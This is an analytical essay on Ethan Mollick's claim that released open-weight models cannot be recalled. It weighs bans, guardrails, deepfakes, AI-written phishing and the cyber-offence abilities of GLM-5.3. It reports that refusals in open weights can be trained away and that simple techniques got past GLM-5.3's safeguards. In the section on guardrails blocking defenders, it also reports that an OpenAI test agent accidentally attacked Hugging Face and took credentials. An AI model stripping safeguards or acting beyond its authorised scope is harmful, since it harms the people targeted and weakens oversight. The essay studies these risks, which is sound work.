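# Ethan Mollick on open-weight AI models that cannot be recalled

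## Mollick's argument that released AI models cannot be taken back

Ethan Mollick is a professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he studies entrepreneurship and innovation. He writes the newsletter One Useful Thing and wrote *Co-Intelligence* (2024), a bestselling guide to working with AI. Penguin published his second book on the subject, *Co-Existence*, in October 2026. TIME put him on its 2024 list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

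In a series of posts beginning in December 2023, Mollick argued that AI could no longer be recalled because companies had released capable models for free download. Anyone who had downloaded one could keep, change and run it, whatever the company or a government later decided. He concluded that no policy could effectively ban AI. By June 2026 he had partly changed his view, writing that the US government could effectively ban open-weight models. One part of his early argument is very solid, but he overstated another.

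### Weights, open models and closed models

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can run the model. They can also alter it by training it a little further on examples they choose, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

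The makers of ChatGPT and Claude keep that file private. Their models are closed, meaning they run only on servers that the developer controls or licenses. A user's request goes to the server, which sends back an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file.

People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, and counts Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as open weights only. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the formal definition of open source. In his early posts, Mollick writes "open source" where Lambert would write "open weights". The distinction does not affect Mollick's argument, since people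 need only the weights to run or alter a model.

Developers also try to stop their models from helping with harmful requests, using measures usually called guardrails. Some guardrails are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse. Others run on the server, outside the model. For example, Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

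When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it changes the copy on its servers, and every user's next request goes to the changed model. It can also withdraw the model by switching it off. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a better version, take down the download page, or attach a stricter licence to the next release. These steps don't change the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer has no way to send them a correction.

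### The argument as Mollick made it

Mollick published *An AI Haunted World* in One Useful Thing on 19 December 2023. He began with something he had done that week. He had a model from Mistral, a French company, running on his home computer, and he rated it more powerful than the original ChatGPT, then about a year old. A slightly less powerful one was running on his iPhone. Neither needed an internet connection, and nobody else had access to his data. (He did not say which models these were. Mistral had released one called Mistral 7B in September and a larger one, Mixtral, that same month, so they were probably those two.)

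Mollick's argument rests largely on the models running without an internet connection, which means no company can refuse a request or close an account. He pointed out that once such models are released, anyone can modify them or use them however they like. A few large technology companies therefore no longer had language models to themselves. He concluded that there was "no longer a policy that can effectively ban AI", nor one that could broadly restrict how people used it. He expected more targeted spam to be an early harm, because there was already evidence that models of about this level could write personalised messages that people click on.

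He also thought the models would spread quickly. A week earlier, Microsoft had released one that he judged to be as capable as the Mistral model on his phone but a third as demanding to run. Someone had an AI running on a watch. He thought the release of open models had already partly settled whether people would live in a world with AI everywhere.

*Signs and Portents* (One Useful Thing, 6 January 2024) applied the same argument to the courts. The New York Times had just sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and some people who worried about AI saw the suit as a sign that the technology might be hitting limits. Mollick said he was no legal expert and had no view on the merits, but he thought it "extremely unlikely" that any ruling would do much to reverse the spread of AI, for three reasons. Companies such as Adobe already trained only on data they had clear rights to, so large firms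 had a way forward even if the Times won. Open models "cannot be stopped". And the law differs between countries; Japan, as he read it, did not apply copyright to training data at all.

Mollick described open models as "already released into the wild and being developed all over the world". These are two separate facts. No court can undo the release of a model's files, but the companies and governments developing more models could stop. The strength of the claim that open models "cannot be stopped" depends on which of these facts it rests on.

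In the same post, after showing a deepfake of himself, Mollick said that open models on a home computer could already fake voices, photos and emails, so shutting down AI development would not bring back the information landscape of 2022. This claim is narrower than the one about bans and much easier to defend.

### The best models were still closed

*An AI Haunted World* describes a "huge gap" between two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and models roughly as good as the original ChatGPT. The weaker group included all the open models, including the one on Mollick's computer. He advised readers to use the smartest model they could get for work or learning, even though it would usually be slower and cost more. Size seemed to matter more than specialisation, since GPT-4, with good prompting, had beaten the best purpose-built medical model at answering medical questions.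 Open models were more like inexperienced interns, cheap and good enough at narrow tasks.

This qualification weakens the claim about bans more than he acknowledged. If the best models were all closed in December 2023, a government could have banned them at that time by going to a handful of companies. It could not have removed models of about ChatGPT's original standard. The sentence about bans is therefore true only if "AI" means models of that standard.

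*Co-Intelligence* is more careful than the post, though Mollick finished the book within days of it, at the end of December 2023, as he recalled in One Useful Thing's *What just happened, what is happening next*. In a passage that Wally Boston's *Co-Intelligence* quotes, Mollick writes that regulation lags behind AI, may stifle good uses, and is "likely not going to be enough" to deal with the full risks. That still leaves room for regulation to do quite a lot.

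### Llama, and how long existing models would last

For most of 2024, the test case for open weights was Meta's Llama family of models. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, ranked second of 67 models in general capability when it was released on 23 July 2024, according to *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Mollick discussed it that September in *Scaling*, a One Useful Thing post surveying the five leading GPT-4-class models. He said that Llama was the only one with open weights, and that anyone could download it, use it and, to some extent, modify it. He expected it to evolve quickly as others found ways to extend it. He did not repeat his earlier claim that no policy could ban such models.

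On 19 December 2024, exactly a year after the Mistral post, he reported in One Useful Thing's *What just happened* that a newer and smaller model, Llama 3.3, performed at about GPT-4's level while running offline on his gaming PC. The "huge gap" of the previous December between his home computer and GPT-4 had closed in twelve months, though better closed models had appeared in the meantime.

Whether a model can be recalled also affects Mollick's claim about how long the world would take to absorb the AI it already had. In *Signs and Portents* he guessed that people would need five to ten years just to work out what GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra could do, even if all development stopped. This did not show that AI was beyond recall, because both models were closed and their owners could have switched them off. In November 2024 Mollick made the point to Time about open models. Penn Today's *The gap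 between open and closed AI models might be shrinking* reports him as saying that even with no further progress, it would probably take years before open systems were fully integrated with the world. A month later, with GPT-4's abilities on his own PC, he again gave the figure of five to ten years, this time about a model that no owner could switch off.

He was still giving that figure in March 2026, in a remark about white-collar work that gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026) quotes. The models had improved enormously by then but his figure had stayed the same, which suggests it is a rule of thumb about how slowly organisations change rather than a measurement of any particular model.

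### Three claims of unequal strength

Mollick argues that no policy can ban AI or broadly restrict it, because released copies of models persist and the guardrails on closed services do not apply to them.

The claim that released models persist is sound. To eliminate a popular model, a government would have to find and erase every copy in every country, because any copy it missed could be duplicated perfectly. A government can make a model harder to find by pressuring the sites that distribute it, and fewer people would then look for it, but the remaining copies would work as well as before.

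The claim about guardrails is nearly as strong. A copy on a home computer has no filters, monitoring or account bans. Trained refusals come with the weights, so a freshly downloaded model may refuse a request that ChatGPT would refuse, but the owner can train the refusals away. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, MIT Technology Review reported that researchers have found this surprisingly easy. Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* quotes Mollick as saying at a Wharton webinar that it takes "just a little bit of work". The exception is open models run on somebody else's server, which is how many people use them. The company that runs the server can put filters around an open model just as OpenAI does around a closed one.

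The conclusion about policy does not follow from these two claims. It depends first on what counts as an effective ban. If a ban is effective only when nobody can use AI at all, then the persistence of copies rules it out, but hardly any ban meets that standard. Pirated copies of films persist too, and cinemas still do not show them. A ban that kept AI out of companies, schools and shops would be effective for most purposes, even if hobbyists still had copies. The conclusion is weaker still for broad restrictions. A bank has to follow a rule on how banks may use AI to decide on loans whether its model is open or closed.

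To show that ordinary bans of this kind would fail, Mollick also needed to be right about hosting, hardware and the supply of new models.

The largest models were easier to restrict because most of their users would rely on hosting companies. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* noted that people with extremely high-end hardware might be able to run it themselves, but that most developers would want a hosted service. Meta had lined up 25 companies to help provide the model, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Although a government cannot search every laptop, it could have ordered these companies to stop hosting the model. That would have cut off most of its likely users, though downloaded copies would have remained.

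The model has 405 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, while a good gaming graphics card in 2024 held 24. Rounding the weights to half a byte each still leaves about 200 gigabytes. So in July 2024, an open model near the frontier could not be recalled, in the sense that copies would persist, but nearly everyone who might have wanted to run one at home was unable to.

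On this point, though, later events have supported Mollick. Five months later, Llama 3.3 brought GPT-4's abilities to a gaming PC. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has twice as many weights as the big Llama. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that it runs on two Mac Studios, desktop computers that anyone can buy. Models that need a data centre at first seem to need much less hardware before long, so a ban that relied on controlling hardware would have to cover more ordinary homes and offices each year.

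The permanence of released models does not guarantee a supply of new ones. In *Scaling*, Mollick put the cost of training a GPT-4-class model at $100 million or more, and of the next generation at a billion or more. Hobbyists do not spend that much, so new open models near the frontier come from organisations that can afford to train them and then choose to give them away. In a thread on X, Mollick wrote that, as someone who had long studied open source, he was surprised by how many large firms were embracing it. The usual defence was that openness attracts developers, but he thought money and interesting work would attract them too, as OpenAI and Anthropic had shown. The releases also seemed likely to help competitors, since anyone building a rival to Meta's AI would build it on Llama. If he was right, firms could stop releasing new models for commercial reasons before any government acted.

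Companies have so far kept releasing open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open one matching it. On 3 December 2026 he put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Meta now releases both open and closed models. It released Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, three days before it released Muse Spark Open.

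If the releases did stop, Mollick's best reply would be his point about absorption, since the models already out would go on changing things for years. The strength of that reply depends on what one wants from a model. Llama 3.1 405B ranked second of 67 models on the day it appeared and now shares 169th place among the 248 that Epoch AI tracks. A company choosing a model for serious work would pass it over, but it can still do everything it could do in 2024, including writing persuasive emails for a scammer.

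## Misuse and deepfakes: what guardrails on closed models can prevent

Mollick's early posts warn about scams and deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video of real people saying or doing things they did not). A company that runs a closed model can refuse to help with either and ban customers who keep trying. These measures work best when harmful requests look different from innocent ones, and they work only as long as no downloadable model can help a scammer or deepfake maker just as well.

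### The fakes Mollick made of himself

In February 2023 Mollick made a video of himself giving a lecture he had never given, and he described the steps in *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*. He asked ChatGPT to write a script about startups in his style, and it got his title and career right. He paid $5 to ElevenLabs, which copied his voice from a short recording. Then he gave the audio and one photograph to D-ID, a service that animates faces for $5.99 a month.

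Mollick's deepfake cost $11 and took eight minutes to make, according to WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* (2023). He says in the introduction that 60 seconds of audio is enough, but later mentions uploading two minutes. The fake was stiff and its mouth moved a little oddly, and he hoped it was still obviously fake.

By January 2024, Mollick needed even less material. He gave HeyGen, another commercial service, 30 seconds of video and 30 seconds of his voice, and a couple of minutes later he had an avatar that could say anything in any language. He wrote in One Useful Thing that it even reproduced the way he adjusted his microphone.

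All of these tools ran on their owners' servers, so the companies could have required proof that the customer was the person in the recording, and could have kept records for the police. The demonstrations therefore show how cheap and quick deepfakes had become, but not that nobody could stop them. Mollick wasn't really testing such guardrails, since he was copying himself and a rule requiring the subject's consent would have allowed that.

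Mollick instead based his claim that these changes were "now inevitable" on the open models that people could run at home, and he did not say that those models could make an avatar as good as HeyGen's. In early 2024, strict rules at a few companies might still have kept the most convincing fake videos away from many people for a while. It was already too late for such rules to do the same for fake voices, if Mollick was right that open models could produce them. Scammers can use fake voices over the phone without any video, and WHYY had reported in March 2023 that they were using fake audio to pose as family members in trouble.

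### Scam messages look like ordinary messages

Mollick did not name the study behind his forecast of more targeted spam. It may have been Julian Hazell's *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing* (2023). Phishing means tricking people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to its target. Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write messages for more than 600 British members of parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. He showed that the messages were cheap and plausible, but he did not send them, so he did not test whether they worked.

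Heiding and colleagues (2024) later measured clicks in a test of 101 volunteers, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Generic phishing emails got 12% of their recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote without human help. In September 2025 Reuters, working with Heiding, sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The two tests used different people and messages, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI got worse at phishing. Even an 11% click rate is enough for a scammer, because each message costs almost nothing.

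Mollick was right that models would be good at this, but hosted chatbots wrote the messages in both tests, and their guardrails did not prevent it. Guardrails seem unlikely to stop such messages reliably, because an email asking an employee to check an invoice reads much the same whether or not the invoice is real.

Monitoring may do more than refusals. A company can notice that one account is writing thousands of such emails, even if each looks innocent. Saxe makes this argument about hackers in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Anyone who attacked with a closed model risked exposing their methods, goals and targets to defenders, and he thinks this risk helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, removed the risk because attackers could run it themselves. Saxe considers it the first open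 model widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks on its own. His argument is about incentives, and a count of attackers who switched would be better evidence, but it explains why an open model could matter to criminals even when a closed one is slightly better.

### Taking the guardrails off

In 2024, Mollick warned about scammers when he remarked on how easily the controls on open models can be removed, Knowledge at Wharton reported. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) supports his point, reporting that removing them once took time and deep expertise but has become much easier and more popular.

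Researchers are trying to build guardrails that would still work after a model is downloaded. One approach is to leave harmful material out of the training data, and another is to make the weights resist tampering. But a recent preprint found that no current approach withstands every attack, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review. Leaving out harmful material also seems better suited to preventing misuse in biology than in hacking. A developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but a model needs much of the same knowledge to find flaws in programs as to write good ones.

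### GLM-5.3 and hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. An exploit uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow, such as breaking in. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

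That August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It made the model solely by further training GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed only those two at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Because of the danger, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

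Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

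Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a free model of similar ability threatens its business. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude is also weaker evidence than it looks. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would have stopped careless users, but a determined attacker could have removed them with further training. The danger comes mostly from the release of such a capable model, and much less from Z.ai's poor training of it.

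Others besides Anthropic have also found GLM-5.3 capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and that it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model. One success in several attempts is not very reliable, but an attacker can often try again.

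How much harm has followed is much less clear. In early October Nathan Lambert, who had defended open models, wrote that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public sign that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed Black October, then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how people work with software.

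He gave an example of why a flaw does not cause harm by itself. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. To do any harm, a criminal would still have to put such a site online and get people to visit it. This is a fair point, but the phishing studies found that AI is good at getting people to click on things.

Black October doesn't settle the argument, because a count of disclosures doesn't show which models people used to find the flaws or whether defenders found them first. A rise could be good news if most of the flaws get fixed before anyone exploits them. So far the evidence supports Anthropic on what GLM-5.3 can do and Lambert on the absence of a catastrophe, but a few months is a short time to judge.

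Keeping Mythos closed gave defenders about four months with it before GLM-5.3 appeared, compared with two weeks for Z.ai's partners. Those four months roughly match the lag for hacking, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put at four to seven months when it tested GLM-5.2. Such a head start is useful only if people use it to fix their software.

### When guardrails stop the defender

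In July 2026 OpenAI researchers who were testing an AI agent accidentally let it attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The agent took tens of thousands of automated actions and gained access to some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the request. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send stolen credentials or other sensitive data to an outside firm.

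Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of open models, told this story in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) as evidence that open models make defence easier. He accuses some closed-model companies of stoking fear to win regulation that would hold back their rivals. The story illustrates a drawback of guardrails, because a defender's questions about an attack can look much like an attacker's.

A closed-model company could reduce the problem by giving known defenders looser filters, as Anthropic in effect did with Mythos. But a firm under attack may not have time to apply, and may still not want to share its logs. However, Hugging Face needed a model that could read logs, and GLM-5.2 was already good enough. The case supports having capable open models available, but it is much less relevant to whether anyone should publish the model that is best at breaking into computer systems.

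### Harm compared with what?

People who defend open models often ask about marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a framework for estimating it by comparing open models with closed models and older technology such as web search. If a scammer can already get the same email from ChatGPT, an open model that writes it adds little, except perhaps privacy for the scammer.

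In 2024 this way of counting favoured openness. Princeton Engineering (2024) reports that a team reviewing the evidence found very little to show that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models, or even tools without AI, did. Biology was the main example. An MIT paper had warned that people could get dangerous information from language models, but it did not check whether they could find the same information online. Stanford HAI recounts that when RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, people with a model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet.

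Those studies were about finding information, which is easier than doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. With so few finishers in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is mildly reassuring about the mid-2025 models it tested, but people can now download better ones, so it can't settle the question for current models.

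A marginal-risk test also has a weakness when nobody can recall a release, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. GLM-5.3 may add only a little risk to GLM-5.2, and its successor only a little to GLM-5.3, so every release could pass while the total risk kept growing. A fairer test would also compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the day before Mythos.

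### Rules on publishing and use

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in a column for Lawfare, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, defence depends on fixing software faster, whichever model the attacker uses.

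Governments can restrict the publication of some deepfakes by law. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Both rules apply whether the image came from a closed service or from a model on somebody's home computer. The platform can be identified and fined even if nobody can find the person who made the image.

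The removal duty is only about six months old, so there has been little time to measure its effect. Counting removals would show whether platforms comply, but it would miss images that people share privately. Two days is long enough for an image to spread through a school. The Act covers only intimate images, so it would not apply to a fake of Mollick giving a lecture or a cloned voice asking somebody's parents for money. Fraud is already illegal, but the police have to find the fraudster, who may be in another country.

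A closed image service can usually recognise and refuse requests for sexual images of children. But much of this material comes from open models such as Stable Diffusion, Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024). Platforms can take the images down, but that doesn't solve the problem for the police, who use such images to find and rescue children. Bommasani worried that investigators can't tell which images show a real child, and that their capacity won't grow tenfold to keep up.

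## Whether governments can ban open-weight models

In December 2023 Mollick thought no policy could effectively ban AI, because people already had models on their home computers. On 25 June 2026 he wrote that the US government "could absolutely effectively ban open weights models" by stopping American companies from using or hosting them. He acknowledged that people could still download the files, but he did not expect regulation to leave open source as a loophole.

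A model on somebody's hard drive was as hard to recall in 2026 as in 2023, but Mollick had changed what he counted as an effective ban. He no longer required a ban to stop people from using AI at home, as he had in 2023, only to make companies stop using it.

Two weeks earlier, on 11 June, he had also doubted that frontier models would stay open. He thought they cost too much to give away, and he expected governments, including China's, to step in. By the end of June, then, he accepted that a government could outlaw commercial use, and that governments or developers could stop the release of new open frontier models.

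His doubt about supply has not come true so far. Moonshot, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo followed by early December. But there are signs of tightening. Lambert lists licence terms that require large businesses selling access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open to sign a separate agreement, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would reduce supply more than anything Washington could do, since most of the best open models are Chinese.

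### What a ban would reach

People who replied to Mollick objected that a ban would give China an advantage, and that users would turn to foreign hosts or run the models locally.

An individual could easily get around a ban by using a model hosted abroad. That is riskier for an American company, which would be breaking the law on systems that its own employees and auditors can see. Mollick had already conceded that individuals, at least, could run models locally, but companies can run them on their own machines too. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

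The House committee gives a better reason to doubt that a ban could be enforced. Somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A company that buys the product may not know that it is using a banned model. Large firms would probably demand assurances from their suppliers, but some smaller ones would still use banned models.

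The objection about China concerns whether a ban would be wise, since even an effective ban could be a mistake. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the administration about their reliance on Chinese open models, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, and one founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" without them. People lobbying against a rule have reasons to exaggerate, but founders would have little to fear from a ban they could ignore, so their alarm is some evidence that Mollick was right in June.

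### The hardware that large models need

Mollick's 2023 argument began with a model on his own computer, but the best open models no longer fit on one computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. If it used as much memory per weight as Muse Spark Open, whose 816 billion weights fit on two Mac Studios, it would need about seven Mac Studios.

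Smaller models do fit at home, but they are weaker. Mozilla compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. The best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best on a single graphics chip twenty-three points below. For comparison, GLM-5.2 was nine points behind Claude Fable 5 in June, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

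A model on the scale of Claude Mythos might need far more. In April, Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that such a model would have about 8 trillion weights and take roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips to run, at something like $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat these numbers as ground truth. The arithmetic is plausible, since a hundred H100s with 80 gigabytes each could just hold 8 trillion weights at one byte per weight. Lambert concluded that an open Mythos would make the best attackers stronger without giving every teenager on the internet a dangerous weapon.

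An attacker may not need anything that big. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one run through a long simulated attack at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House committee. A successful ransomware gang could afford even Lambert's figure of $10,000 a day, which would be a trivial expense for a government.

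Because of the hardware these models need, a ban would work well on companies that rely on American hosts and on hobbyists who can't afford the machines. Organised criminals and foreign states are the main security reason for a ban, but they could evade it most easily.

### The ban that Washington considered

The US government had been considering ways to restrict Chinese models since 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked both ideas.

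Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, revived them. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how far to intervene, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The cloud ban was close to the method Mollick had described a month earlier.

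On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models give customers control over their own data and spare startups the cost of training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

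*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported in late July that Google and OpenAI had joined but Anthropic had not. The positions roughly match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run. OpenAI's position is harder to explain, because it signed the letter even though the Times reported that it and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Commercial motives don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to check the arguments independently of who signed the letter.

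After the outcry the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), its framework for reviewing new AI models covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily, and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That may be too final, since The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models, and Axios described the question of Chinese models as far from resolved.

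Mollick's claim that a ban would work therefore remains untested. Opposition from industry stopped it before anybody had to enforce it.

### Mollick's countdown

Those who want restrictions often point to hacking, and the time available to prepare for it depends on how long open models take to catch up. On 16 June 2026 Mollick estimated that organisations had 4 to 8 months to secure their IT systems before open models could hack as well as Mythos. He put the total lag at 8 to 12 months, so he was assuming that about 4 months had already passed. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cited Epoch AI's figure of 4 months for the lag, which would leave no time on Mollick's assumption.

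However, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, only about two months before the post. Mollick may have been counting from an earlier date, when Anthropic had the model but had not announced it, or he may have been estimating loosely. Counting from April, his lag left 6 to 10 months and Naam's left about two, so Naam's countdown would have run out in mid-August.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two weeks before the planned release of its weights. Naam's figure was therefore nearly right, if GLM-5.3 counts as a Mythos-class model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two models' ability to build complete exploits without human help. The House committee cited Anthropic's findings and wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind on cybersecurity.

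Epoch AI's own measurement of hacking ability suggests otherwise. In October, its *Open-weight models* rated GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from late August gives roughly February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. A model could perhaps build exploits about as well as Mythos and still do worse across a wider set of hacking tests. If the wider tests are the better guide, Mollick's lag could still be right. Counting that lag from April, an open Mythos-class model would arrive between December 2026 and April 2027.

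### Why measurements of the lag differ

Naam's four-month figure came from an index of general ability, and the lag in hacking may be different. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the day of Mollick's countdown. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, but as good at hacking as one from February 2026. It was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Epoch's results for the best open models show the opposite pattern, with a lag of four months overall and six to seven months in hacking.

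Even two tests of hacking can give different estimates of how far an open model lags. On short tests of particular skills, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would match the jump that Mythos had just made.

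The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. It is also close to Mollick's estimate of 8 to 12 months, so his estimate was more defensible than it looks next to Naam's figure.

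Raschka measures an open model's lag from the day a closed model becomes available to the public, so he doesn't count Mythos Preview, which only trusted defenders could use. He also keeps counting days after the open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because another 29 days had passed.

On Raschka's measure, a ban on Chinese models alone would now set American users of open models back by 84 days, the difference between Kimi's 93 days and the 177 of Ergo, the best American open model. The setback would probably have been larger in July, before Meta and Amazon released their new models. A ban would also affect more than ability. The House committee found that the United States had no competitive open model at the price and performance the market wanted.

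A short lag can hide a large difference in ability, because closed models improve so quickly. Mozilla estimated both, using data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete. In its estimate, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the length they can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models take to improve by that factor:

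5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

If closed models start improving faster, the same lag in months will mean a bigger difference in what they can do.

### Restraint, openness and limits on use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for restraint before releasing increasingly capable open models because a developer cannot take back a dangerous one. If it holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, it can still publish the weights later, and people will have lost some months of use. Just Security proposes testing every model, open or closed, American or Chinese, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Passing could then be a condition for selling or offering a model in the American market.

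That would be fairer than singling out Chinese companies, but a Chinese model that failed the test could still be online for anyone to download. A model can also pass and become more dangerous afterwards. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models because it did not try to tune them for the tasks, which attackers would have good reason to do.

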